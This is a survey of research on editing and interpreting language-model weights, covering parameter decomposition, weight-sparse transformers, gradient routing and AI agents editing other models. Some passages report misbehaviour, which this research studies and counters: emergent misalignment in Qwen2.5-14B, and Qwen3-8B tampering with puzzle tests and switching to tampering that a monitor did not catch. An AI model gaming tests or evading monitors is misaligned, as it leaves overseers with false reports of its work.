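
### During training, afterwards or at run time

The main tests of Steer2Edit didn't include emergent misalignment, so they don't show whether a weight edit could remove it. Nadaf tried all three points of intervention on Qwen2.5-14B. Before any harmful training, Nadaf had the model read identical answers after a description of the speaker as either reckless or careful. Nadaf then used the differences in the model's activations to find a small set of persona directions.

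| Intervention | Effect on misaligned answers | Effect on the behaviour it was trained for |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the directions from activations during training | Fell from 27.7% to 0% | Disappeared |
| Stop the weights from changing along them during training | 26.6%, compared with 26.7% | Mostly remained |
| Edit the weights after training, in three ways | No reliable reduction | Fell more than misalignment in some tests |
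| Delete the directions while the finished model runs | Fell by about a third | Not reported |

Only the first intervention prevented misalignment completely, and deleting random directions in the same way had almost no effect. The loss of the trained behaviour is a serious drawback, though the way it was measured accounts for part of the loss. The trained behaviour was giving reckless advice, which Nadaf scored on the same scale as misalignment, so any method that improved the model's answers in general would have lowered both scores. The results for *BLOCK-EM* suggest that the loss can be avoided in at least some cases.

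Intervening at run time has usually left much of the problem in place. Deleting a direction reduced misalignment in one of Drake and Eberstadt's models from 21.4 to 9.8 per cent. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), steering a misaligned Llama-3.3-70B towards honesty reduced the rate from 40.7 per cent to between 21 and 24. Steering GPT-4o with features from a sparse autoencoder removed more of the misalignment, but the models and tests differ too much to tell whether the autoencoder was the reason.

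The failure of the weight edits resembles the earlier finding that tracing a fact does not show which layer to edit. Nadaf found the persona directions in the activations and used a simple method to translate them into weight changes. Those changes barely overlapped with the directions in which the harmful training had moved the weights. In one edit, Nadaf removed only 0.3 per cent of the total change from training. Nadaf did not try editing the more heavily changed directions after training, so a better weight edit may exist.

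To test whether one of these edits had removed the tendency or only hidden it, Nadaf added the persona directions back to the edited model's activations in increasing amounts. If the edit had removed the tendency, it should have taken a larger amount to make the model favour misaligned answers, but it took the same amount as in the unedited model. Some prompts could also bring the tendency back when nothing was added to the activations, so a low rate of misaligned answers to ordinary questions would not have shown that the edit had removed it.

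## Splitting a trained network's weights into separate mechanisms

Nadaf found directions for a harmful character in a model's activations, but weight edits based on those directions did not reliably remove the character. Part of the difficulty is that a feature describes what a model represents, while a lasting edit has to change the weights that compute the feature or respond to it. The feature's direction alone does not show which weights those are. Goodfire, the interpretability company where Cammarata works, similarly says in a summary of its research that reading a model's activations does not immediately explain the computations behind them.

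Some researchers therefore use parameter decomposition, in which they write the weights as a sum of components that each do one job, so that an editor could delete or change one component without changing the others. Sparse autoencoders don't offer this, because they split up activations. Related methods train a simpler function to imitate a whole layer, but Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that such an imitation is hard to relate back to the weights, which makes it hard to edit the weights predictably.

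### Writing the weights as a sum

Bushnaq and colleagues, half of whom work at Goodfire, set four requirements:

1. The components add up to the original weights.
2. The network needs as few of them as possible on any one input.
3. Removing the components it doesn't need, in any combination, leaves the output unchanged.
4. Each component is as simple as possible.

The simplest useful component is a rank-one weight matrix, uvᵀ, the same form as the weight change ROME makes to edit a fact. It multiplies u by the dot product v·x, which measures how far the input x points along v.

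The first requirement alone allows far too many splits. Suppose a layer takes in two numbers and passes both on unchanged. It can be split into component A, which passes on the first number, and component B, which passes on the second. It can also be split into C, which outputs the average of the two numbers twice, and D, which outputs the difference between each number and that average. Both pairs add up to the layer's weights.

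| Input | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, −0.5) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (−0.5, 0.5) |
| (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |

If the layer only receives inputs like the first two, A and B are the better split, because each input needs just one of them. If the two numbers are always equal or always opposite, C and D are better for the same reason. The weights alone therefore don't determine which split is better, and researchers also have to look at how the network uses them on real inputs.

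### Three versions of the method

Braun and colleagues introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition in January 2025. Each of its components, P₁, P₂ and so on, is a full set of weights for the whole network. For each input, the method uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output, then runs the network with only the highest-scoring ones. Training adjusts the components to reduce

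L = ‖θ − (P₁ + P₂ + …)‖² + β × (change in output) + α × (complexity of the components used)

where θ stands for the original weights. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms*, Lee Sharkey, one of the inventors, calls this "a sort of model unmerging".

In one test, a toy network handled 100 separate inputs with fewer than 100 neurons. Parameter decomposition found 100 components in the network's first weight matrix, one for each input. But each component takes up as much memory as the whole network, and the method never got beyond toy networks.

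Stochastic parameter decomposition followed in June 2025. It splits each table of weights separately into rank-one pieces, which are much cheaper to store. A table with 768 rows and 768 columns has 589,824 entries, while a rank-one piece of it needs only 1,536 numbers. It also replaces the gradient estimates with a second network, which predicts the importance, g, of every component on every input, from 0 to 1. During training, a program multiplies each component by a random number m between g and 1:

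W′ = m₁u₁v₁ᵀ + m₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

L = (change in output when W′ replaces W) + λ(g₁ᵖ + g₂ᵖ + …)

Another term keeps the sum of the components close to the original weights. The program may weaken a component with importance 0 by any amount, or remove it, but must leave one with importance 1 intact. The second network therefore can't rate a component as unimportant unless the output stays nearly the same when that component is removed. Goodfire's *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition* compares this to Jenga, the game of pulling blocks from a tower without toppling it.

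The method found the right components in a network that compresses five inputs into two numbers, as in Elhage and colleagues' experiments, and then passes those numbers through an extra layer that leaves them unchanged. It found one component per input in the tables of weights that compress and recover the inputs, and two always-active components in the extra layer. Another team applied the method to a single layer of GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, but nobody used it on a complete language model.

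In May 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues published the third version, VPD (adversarial parameter decomposition). Random removals can miss a harmful combination. Suppose one component adds 5 to the score of a word and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so a careless method might call both unimportant, but removing either one alone changes the score. VPD searches for the permitted removals that do the most damage and trains the components to withstand them. Its loss has five terms:

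L = β₁(change under the worst removals found) + β₂(change under random removals) + β₃(total importance) + β₄(a penalty on components in frequent use) + β₅‖Δ‖²

The fourth term discourages components that combine unrelated jobs. Δ is what remains of the weights after subtracting all the components. Counting Δ as one more component makes the components sum exactly to the weights, and the last term keeps Δ small.

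### What VPD found in a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and applied VPD to it. They allowed up to 38,912 components and found 9,972 in use. The model needed an average of 205 of these for each token. Many of the 9,972 had recognisable roles. One responded to "it", and another to verbs such as "is" and "seems", mainly after words like "it" or "there".

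The components reproduce the model only roughly. Using only the components rated important for each input, the model predicts text about as well as the original did after 12 per cent of its training. The third requirement also holds only when the search for harmful removals is short. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the damage with KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predicted probabilities match. The divergence was 0.83 when the search ran for 20 steps and 25 when it ran for 160. For comparison, deleting every table of weights they had decomposed gives 67. A divergence of 25 is far from an unchanged output, though they argue that withstanding every possible removal would not necessarily be desirable.

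Their analysis of one sentence shows why the search matters to someone editing a model. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Six components are enough to predict "her" on their own, with a probability of 0.895. Four of them carry the information that a princess is female to the next word, and two respond to "lost" by making a pronoun more likely. But when the search could restore harmful combinations of the omitted components, the probability fell below 0.0005. A circuit with 150 components withstood the search much better, with a probability of 0.443. An editor who relied on the six components would have missed most of the computation, including parts that suppress competing answers.

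The researchers also tested editing by rewriting part of the computation that predicts emoticons, which they call a proof of concept. They went further in their announcement, available as a recording from LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026), where they described parameter decomposition as "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". Goodfire has a commercial interest in that being true, and later tests on larger models give reasons to doubt it.

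### Decomposing only the part an editor needs

An editor who wants to change one behaviour may not need components for everything else. In July 2026, Vigouroux and Sharkey proposed a version of parameter decomposition that needs less compute in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*. Running ordinary parameter decomposition on only the inputs of interest is not enough, because those inputs exercise the weights in only a few directions. The components can take any values in the other directions, so deleting one has unpredictable effects on other text.

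Vigouroux and Sharkey instead train on two streams of text. On the target text, the chosen components must reproduce the network's output even when a search removes whatever amount of the remainder, Δ, does the most damage. On ordinary text, the remainder stays in place and handles everything the target text never uses. Training penalizes the use of components on both streams, which discourages components that interfere with ordinary text. In the toy network with 100 inputs, the method took about 500 training steps to recover the three mechanisms the researchers targeted, compared with 2,500 for a full decomposition.

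They then targeted CSS, the code that controls how web pages look, in Bushnaq and colleagues' four-layer model. The targeted decomposition took about 7 per cent of the computation of the full one and produced 1,638 components. A model made of only these components still predicted CSS fairly well but failed at other languages, and on English text it often predicted "the" regardless of context. Deleting all 1,638 would also have worsened predictions on other text, because many of them are used outside CSS too. The researchers looked for components used almost only in CSS, such as one that handles indentation in CSS but not in Python. Deleting components like this made the model worse at CSS without changing its performance on other languages.

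Vigouroux and Sharkey made their most precise edits to a 12-layer model with 85 million weights, not counting those that convert tokens to and from vectors. The model had memorised the lines Python programmers usually use to load the numpy and pandas libraries, "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". They found 248 components that process these lines. Deleting the ones specific to numpy or pandas erased the memorised endings, and the divergence on other text stayed below 0.01. When they instead decomposed the model using the two lines alone, deleting any of the resulting components badly damaged the model's output on other text.

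The researchers also took two pairs of components, each with one for numpy and one for pandas, and swapped the directions that the components in each pair write to. They rescaled these directions and left the ones the components read from unchanged. The edited model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", including inside longer programs. It still predicted "np" and "pd" normally in unrelated contexts, and its predictions barely changed on most other text. This is better evidence than the deletions, because training had rewarded components that could be removed safely, but not ones that could be rewired. The researchers tried the swap on only these two pairs, so they did not pick the result from many attempts.

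Vigouroux and Sharkey did not test their method against ROME or other factual editing methods on the same task, so this comparison covers only the approaches. An editor using ROME states the new fact and assumes that an MLP stores the old one as a value attached to a key. An editor using targeted decomposition supplies examples of the text to be explained and does not assume where the relevant weights are. One of the swapped pairs was in an attention layer, which ROME never edits.

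But two memorised lines of code are easier to target than a fact that people can express in many ways, and Vigouroux and Sharkey expect facts to need more elaborate choices of text and edits. A decomposition can also miss a backup mechanism. If either of two mechanisms is enough to produce an answer, training can keep one as a component and leave the other in the remainder, so deleting the component would not remove the knowledge. A rough check found no signs of this for numpy and pandas, but some for CSS.

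### How much else moves when a component goes

In September 2026, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) tested weight edits on larger models in *Weights Read and Write Features*. Their own method, ASPD (activation-supported parameter decomposition), learns features and weight components together. It gives each component one feature and switches the component on only when that feature is active. If W is a table of weights and x its input, training reduces

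L = ‖Wx − (sum of u(v·x) over the components switched on)‖² + (error in rebuilding the activations from the features)

The first term compares the components with the output of the table itself. VPD compares the network's final outputs, which gives a less direct signal when many layers lie in between. Cao and colleagues also adapted the transcoder, an auxiliary network that imitates a layer through a large set of features, by treating each feature as a weight component.

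They decomposed one table of weights in each of three language models. For each test they picked a target feature, estimated which components affected it most, and subtracted up to 50 of those from the weights. They then ran a million tokens through the edited model and measured the change in every feature at that table's output:

localisation = (change in the target feature) / (change in all features, including the target)

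If the target changes by 3 units and all the other features together by 57, the localisation is 3/60, or 5 per cent. Cao and colleagues also divided the localisation by the value from deleting the same number of random components. A ratio above 1 means that a larger share of the change fell on the target than with random deletion. The table gives the ratio for single target features, with the localisation in brackets.

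| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 3.1 (4.0%) | 2.7 (1.3%) | 6.7 (5.3%) |
| Adapted transcoder | 3.0 (4.9%) | 4.3 (1.2%) | 2.5 (5.0%) |
| VPD | 0.9 (1.7%) | 0.5 (0.4%) | 0.9 (2.0%) |
| VPD, also trained on the table's own output | 0.3 (0.7%) | 0.7 (0.6%) | 1.1 (2.1%) |

For edits aimed at sets of up to 50 features, ASPD's ratio on Qwen3-8B rose to 11.1, and VPD's was 0.8.

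ASPD and the adapted transcoder did better than chance on all three models, and VPD usually did not. But even in ASPD's best result in the table, about 95 per cent of the change fell outside the target. Many of those changes may be tiny and spread over tens of thousands of features, and the score doesn't measure whether they altered the model's answers. The ratio can also exaggerate differences between methods. On Qwen3-8B, ASPD and the adapted transcoder had almost the same localisation, but ASPD's ratio was much higher, mainly because deleting its random components was less localised (roughly 0.8 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for the transcoder's).

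The test favours methods built on activations. Its target features come from a sparse autoencoder, and ASPD and the adapted transcoder learn their components through similar features. Cao and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder for the test, which rules out the crudest form of bias, but components that follow such features should still score well. VPD's training instead rewards components that can be removed without changing the model's final answers. If a deletion disturbs features that later layers don't use, the test counts this as a side effect even though the model's behaviour is unchanged.

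This bias is unlikely to explain all of VPD's poor results. Cao and colleagues also gave a language model five passages, four on which the network used one component and one on which it used another, and asked it to find the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20 per cent of the time. The language model succeeded 20 per cent of the time with VPD's components from Gemma-2-2B and 22 per cent with those from Qwen3-8B, compared with 62 and 57 per cent with ASPD's. Stricter rules for when a component counts as in use hardly raised VPD's scores. VPD, at least as Cao and colleagues trained it, seems to have found little in these models that anyone could interpret. On GPT-2 small it scored 37 per cent, but its edits were still no better than random.

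ASPD drops parameter decomposition's requirement that the components add up to the original weights, because Cao and colleagues found that it generally made the adapted transcoder worse. A component can therefore help imitate the table's output without being part of the table. Subtracting such a component still changes the weights, but this may add a new influence instead of removing an old one.

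### One decomposition or many

Many different decompositions can reproduce a network's output. If a decomposition reflects the network's own structure, repeated attempts should find much the same components. The evidence for this is mixed. When Bushnaq and colleagues allowed VPD up to eight times as many components, the number in use stayed about the same, whereas transcoders given larger dictionaries split their features into narrower ones. But Vigouroux and Sharkey report that two full decompositions of the same model from different random starts produced components whose closest matches had an average similarity of only about 0.5, where 1 means identical. Their targeted decompositions agreed more closely, but these found 77 components for the two Python lines in the four-layer model, where the full decomposition uses 1,708.

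Some of this disagreement is harmless. If a layer receives every mixture of two numbers and passes both on, there is no reason to prefer A and B over C and D, and deleting the whole layer has the same result either way. Deleting only A produces a different network from deleting only C, but neither deletion removes a separate mechanism. Repeated decompositions could reveal such cases, because the individual components would vary while their sum stayed the same.

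The strongest evidence would come from edits that the training did not cover. Researchers would use a component's role to predict which answers will change when they edit it and which will not, then test the prediction on new kinds of text. They would also compare the results with those from rival decompositions that reproduce the network equally well. The numpy and pandas swap passed a small version of this test. Planting known mechanisms in a larger model would add ground truth, which parameter decomposition has so far had only in toy networks.

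## A language model trained to have few connections

Parameter decomposition looks for separate mechanisms in the weights of a trained network. Leo Gao, who wants researchers to understand neural networks completely, instead worked with colleagues at OpenAI to train networks that are less tangled from the start. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes small language models that predict Python code using weights that are almost all zero. A weight of zero passes nothing between the parts of the network it links, so it is equivalent to a missing connection.

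### Training with a limit on connections

After each training step, a program keeps the largest weights in each table, whether positive or negative, and sets the rest to zero. A weight set to zero can come back if a later step makes it large enough. The program keeps every weight at first and usually reduces the number it keeps over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is left. According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a neuron in an ordinary, or dense, model has thousands of connections, while one in these models has a few dozen at most.

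Reading a concept takes more connections when it is spread across several entries of the residual stream, called channels, than when it is stored in one. Suppose the outputs of four neurons depend on whether the text is inside a quotation. If the model stores this information in one channel, the neurons need one connection each, or four in total. If it stores the information as a mixture of three channels, they need three each, or twelve in total. A model with few connections should therefore give a concept its own channel where it can. This should reduce superposition, which depends on mixtures.

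### A circuit that closes quotation marks

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. In one, the model has to close quoted text with the same quotation mark, single or double, that opened it.

To find the circuit for a task, they froze the model's weights and pruned its nodes. They trained an on-off switch for every node, meaning every neuron, every channel inside an attention head, and every point where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. Nodes that were switched off stayed at their average activation. The switches were trained to leave on as few nodes as possible while keeping the task loss down to 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86 per cent. Circuits in the sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predict code equally well.

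The circuit for quotation marks works in four steps:

1. The token that opens the quotation writes to the residual stream. The tokens for single and double marks write different values.
2. Two neurons in the first MLP read those values. One, the detector, is active for either kind of mark. The other gives the type, positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
3. A later attention head uses the detector to decide where to look and copies the type from there to the end of the text.
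4. A positive value makes the double closing mark more likely, and a negative value makes the single one more likely.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an opening double quotation mark and two words come before the closing mark. The type is +1 at the opening mark and 0 at each word, and the head scores the opening mark 5 and each word 0. Attention turns scores into shares by raising *e* to each score and dividing by the total, so the opening mark gets about 99 per cent. The head therefore delivers +0.99, or −0.99 if the opening mark was single.

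The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. The model could still do the task when Gao and colleagues switched off everything outside the circuit, but did very badly when they switched off only the circuit.

The second result measures damage only to the target task, so it doesn't show that the edit was clean. The two neurons and two attention channels at the centre of the circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only 9 of them. Deleting these four components would also cut the other 32. Gao and colleagues also found that some nodes in the circuit respond to other things in ordinary code.

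Gao and colleagues used their understanding of another circuit to predict the model's mistakes. This circuit closes a list with one bracket, or with two if the list is inside another list. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far, and another treats a high average as a sign of a nested list. Two open brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, and one gives 0.1, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. But two open brackets in 40 tokens give only 0.05, so they predicted that the model would close a long nested list with only one bracket. They confirmed that the full model does this, as do dense models of similar ability. They also got the sparse model to close a flat list with two brackets by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before it.

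These predictions concern new inputs rather than edits, but anyone editing a network needs to predict its behaviour in a similar way. The team interpreted three circuits by hand, and each took about a day of a researcher's time, even though the behaviour was simple.

### Circuits that the model may not use

A pruned circuit can do a task in a way that the full model doesn't. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained similar models on simple stories and mostly reproduced the main result. Sparse models had smaller circuits on two tasks. On a third, the advantage was smaller, and one of the three sparse models had no advantage.

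Drori then pruned a model for a nonsense task, in which the correct next word was "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's. About 30 nodes were enough for more than 95 per cent accuracy, compared with about 10 for a sensible version of the task that used "she" and "he". Nothing in training would have taught the model the nonsense rule, so pruning must have assembled much of the circuit from parts that do other things.

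A more realistic test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". The pronoun should match the first name, but the two people in the sentences used for pruning were always of opposite sexes, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. The full model cannot have relied on that shortcut, because it was right 81 per cent of the time when both people were of the same sex. Many of the pruned circuits did rely on it, and they got almost all of the same-sex sentences wrong. Anyone who trusted one of these circuits when editing the model would be mistaken about what the model computes.

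Drori blames the pruning rather than the sparse training. He also switched nodes off by setting them to zero, because this gave smaller circuits, but he suspects that setting them to their average values, as OpenAI did, might have given more faithful ones. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits do not meet the strictest standards of faithfulness. A commenter who works on parameter decomposition had seen the same problem and recommended searching, as VPD does, for the combination of omitted parts that does the most damage when restored.

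Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, removed one MLP weight at a time without first choosing a task. They had a language model write a rule for where in the text the predictions changed. For one weight, the affected words clustered around verbs of speech such as "shouted". They then restored the weight only where the rule applied, and separately only where it did not. A rule passed if the first restoration undid at least 75 per cent of the damage and the second undid no more than 25 per cent. The table gives the share of non-zero weights whose rule reliably passed on new text.

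| Model | Weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 15% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly helps, but at least 85 per cent of the remaining connections have no reliable short description. Also, a rule for when a weight matters does not fully explain what the weight does.

### The cost of sparsity

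For a model of fixed size, removing more connections makes the circuits smaller and the predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of non-zero weights has smaller circuits and predicts better, because training can choose from more possible connections. But Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run, partly because AI chips get most of their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers. When the non-zero entries in a table are scattered, the chips must either process the zeros too or use much slower circuitry. Gao and colleagues expect better software to narrow the gap but not to close it. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls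 the extra computation a "terrible cost", which he accepts because the resulting circuits are so clean.

### Linking a sparse model to a dense one

Interpreting an existing dense model might be a less compute-intensive use of a sparse model. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them before every attention and MLP layer. Training rewards accurate translation. It also rewards the sparse model when switching from either model to the other partway through a run gives the same predictions as the dense model alone.

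An editor can then change a channel in the sparse model and translate that change to the dense model's activations. Gao and colleagues tried this with two four-layer models. They gave the dense model text that opened with a double quotation mark, and set the sparse model's channel for the type of mark to the value it takes for a single mark. When they translated this change to the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to close the quotation with a single mark.

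In the second test, the team used a channel that distinguishes lines of code that should end in a colon from lines that shouldn't. Changing it made the dense model more likely to add a colon after "return True", where none belongs, but the effect was weaker. Both tests are examples of steering. The team measured the intended answer and calls the results preliminary, so the side effects of translated changes are still an open question.

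### Deciding in advance where knowledge goes

An editor who knows where something is in a network may not need a readable mechanism just to remove it. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) describes a way to choose the location before training. The network processes every example as usual, but for chosen data, the training program blocks or reduces weight changes outside a chosen region. After training, the developer deletes that region.

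In the largest test, Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 700 million parameters and routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "PCR", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on biology texts relevant to weapons and by 1.94 on general text, so the deletion was not specific to biology. The researchers repaired the model with 32 steps of training on general text, then tried to restore its knowledge of the biology by training on two examples. Afterwards, the loss on biology was still 0.18 above its original level, while the loss on general text was only 0.03 above.

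Almost all of the increase on biology remained when Cloud and colleagues left the 20 routed tokens out of the measurement, so the region had also taken in related knowledge. They call this absorption. Once the region contains something useful for virology, the model uses it for unlabelled virology too, which leaves less error for the rest of the network to learn from. This gives routing an advantage over filtering out dangerous text, because a filter does nothing about the examples it misses. In tests on children's stories, routing removed a topic more thoroughly than filtering when some examples were unlabelled, though it made the model worse at other stories.

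Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved the method by also training the model on ordinary text with the region switched off, so that the model learns to work without that region. They removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, which used 6 per cent more computation. Restoring the biology took 92 million tokens of training text, compared with 13 million after a standard method of removing knowledge from a finished model. Across a range of smaller models, from 8 to 64 million parameters, less of the unlabelled knowledge leaked into the rest of the network as model size increased.

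Two papers from October 2026 apply routing to models after their main training. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a way to move hazardous knowledge into removable "experts", blocks of neurons that some models switch on only for certain tokens. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) use routing against cheating. They trained Qwen3-8B on number puzzles that it could solve honestly or by tampering with the tests, while a monitor detected only one kind of tampering. When they penalised the tampering that the monitor caught, the model switched to another kind in about 26 per cent of its attempts.

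With routing, the monitor instead determined which weights to update. The model cheated in up to 38 per cent of attempts during training. After Ward and colleagues deleted the region, it almost never cheated, and its success rate on the puzzles was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. They also tried routing on a 32-billion-parameter model, though with only one run per method. Routing does not always preserve ability this well, because the region can absorb useful skills along with the cheating, and deleting it removes those skills too.

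Earlier attempts to locate a fact in a finished model were a poor guide to where to edit it. Routing avoids that problem because the developer chooses the location, but it doesn't reveal how the region works. Developers also have to know what they want to remove before the model learns it, and they can only find out what else the deletion harms by testing.

### Whether readable models have to compete

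Companies will keep deploying dense models as long as sparse ones cost at least a hundred times as much to run. A readable model that nobody uses does not make the models people do use any safer, so readable models will probably matter only if they can compete. Gao and colleagues accept that theirs probably never will. In a comment on *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (leogao, 2025), which announced the work, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo also asked how the method could scale to something as complex as a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels.

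Gao and colleagues reply that small readable models could serve as references for larger ones. They would like to build a series of these models, up to the ability of GPT-3, OpenAI's large model from 2020, and look for patterns of connection that also appear in dense models. Another option is a sparse model bridged to a leading dense model but covering only one important kind of behaviour, such as deception, which would take fewer resources than explaining everything.

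The shared mistake on long lists is some evidence for this reply, since studying a sparse model made it possible to predict correctly how dense ones would fail. One reason for caution is that small networks that had all learned modular addition differed in which parts could be removed safely. An editor can use a reference model to get ideas about what to look for in a larger model, but would still have to check that the larger model works the same way.

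Sparse training may also be unnecessary for this purpose. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports that MLP neurons in ordinary language models give descriptions as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders, and uses these neurons to trace circuits directly. If those circuits are also easy to understand, researchers could study the deployed model itself, with less need for an expensive substitute.

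## One AI model editing the weights of another

Interpreting circuits by hand is slow, even in models trained to be readable, and AI agents might take over some of the work. In November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues at MIT reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, could read, repair and write the weights of other neural networks without training them. They call this weight-space programming.

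In the reading experiments, Astra received the weights of small networks as rows of numbers and had to work out what each network did. It named the game that each of four networks played and the shape that each of three image generators drew. For one repair, it received a network controlling a simulated car that kept stalling on a ramp. Astra changed 3.5 per cent of the weights in a single reply, and the car then succeeded in all 1,024 test runs. In the writing experiments, Astra used a game's rules and source code to produce every weight of a network that plays it. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) recounts these experiments and repeats the study's main tests with Claude Opus 5.5.

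Matthew Honnibal, a critic cited in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026), points out that Astra worked from the weights alone in only three of the experiments. In every experiment on a language model, Astra could run Python code, and in the best-known one it could also run the model it was repairing.

### A small model that could not finish its answers

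That model was Qwen3.5-0.8B, an open language model with about 800 million weights. It writes out its reasoning before it answers, and it often gets stuck repeating passages that begin with "Wait". On MATH-500, a set of 500 difficult mathematics problems, it scored 7.9 per cent, and 93 per cent of its answers reached the 32,768-token limit.

Astra had the weights in a Python session and could test its edits on up to 50 batches of practice problems, averaging about 64 problems per batch. The successful session took about 20.3 hours, according to the Russian business magazine Инк.

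Astra traced the loops to one direction that the MLPs in layers 15 and 19 write to the residual stream. It then subtracted that direction from the output weights of 64 neurons in each layer. Each neuron has 1,024 output weights, so the edit changed 2 × 64 × 1,024 = 131,072 weights, or 0.016 per cent of the model. The table shows the results for different budgets, including scores on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and IFEval (following instructions).

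| Version of Qwen3.5-0.8B | MATH-500 | GSM8K | IFEval | MATH-500 answers at the token limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.9% | 13.8% | 21.0% | 93.0% |
| Edited with 10 batches | 12.3% | 25.7% | 49.0% | 87.2% |
| Edited with 25 batches | 14.1% | 25.1% | 39.9% | 86.4% |
| Edited with 50 batches | 48.1% | 67.1% | 62.3% | 33.1% |

With the two smaller budgets, Astra left most of the loops in place, which suggests it needed feedback from test runs as well as access to the weights. But each row comes from a single session, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

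The scores rose because the edited model finished more of its answers, so they do not mean that it got better at mathematics. When Kundu retested the original Qwen model, it finished only 6.7 per cent of its MATH-500 answers, but all of those were correct. After the most successful edit in Kundu's replication, the model finished about two thirds of its answers and got 85 per cent of those right. The share of finished answers that were correct fell because the edited model also finished problems that the original did not, and these were probably harder.

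Changing the settings can also reduce the looping without editing the model. When Kundu turned off the written reasoning on four easy prompts, none of 256 answers reached the limit. With the reasoning on and words chosen more randomly, the unedited model scored 19.6 per cent on MATH-500.

Takehi and colleagues tried the same approach on Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that rarely loops. Its MATH-500 score was 6.8 per cent before editing and between 7.0 and 7.7 per cent afterwards, whatever the budget. The Russian technology site iXBT explains in *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026) that Gemma's ordinary mistakes in arithmetic and algebra could not be traced to one local fault. Qwen could already solve many of the problems, but one such fault was hiding that ability.

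### The same fault, repaired in a different place

In Kundu's replication, Claude raised Qwen's MATH-500 score to between 51.4 and 58.1 per cent by changing how Qwen converts its final activations into scores for the next token. Astra had instead removed an internal direction.

Part of this edit was equivalent to changing the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. The program that generates the text divides every token's score by the temperature before turning the scores into probabilities. Kundu used a temperature of 0.6. In two of the three runs, Claude multiplied the last normalisation step's weights by 0.6, which multiplies every score by 0.6 and so has the same effect as a temperature of 1.0. (It also strengthens a penalty on words that the model has already used.)

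Suppose the score for "Wait" is 3 points higher than the score for the only alternative. At a temperature of 0.6, the difference becomes 5, and "Wait" has a probability of 99.3 per cent. At a temperature of 1.0, the difference stays at 3, and the probability is 95.3 per cent. The alternative is about seven times as likely at the higher temperature, so the model has more chances to leave the loop.

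Claude also lowered the scores of words like "Wait" and raised the score of the marker that ends the reasoning. Kundu tested a version with only the temperature change to separate its effect from that of the score changes. An answer counts as looping if its ending repeats earlier text.

| Version of Qwen3.5-0.8B | MATH-500 | Answers at the limit | Answers looping | Weights changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
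| Original | 6.7% | 93.3% | 89.7% | None |
| Claude's edit with 10 batches | 51.4% | 39.1% | 4.3% | 18.5 million |
| Claude's edit with 25 batches | 55.2% | 28.8% | 1.4% | 8,192 |
| Claude's edit with 50 batches | 58.1% | 32.7% | 7.1% | 6,144 |
| Temperature change only (× 0.6) | 22.1% | 76.9% | 27.7% | 1,024 |

The temperature change accounts for about a third of the improvement on MATH-500 and nearly all of the improvement in following instructions. The first edit changed far more weights than the others because a bug in Kundu's software kept Claude from saving the simpler version.

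During one run, Claude decided against removing an internal direction because the difference between looping and finished answers also reflected ordinary reasoning and the difficulty of the problem. The same doubt reasonably applies to Astra's diagnosis. Astra's edit shows that the direction affects looping, but Claude stopped most of the loops without changing it. As with Wang and Veitch's edits for truthfulness, a successful edit in one place does not show that the behaviour is stored there.

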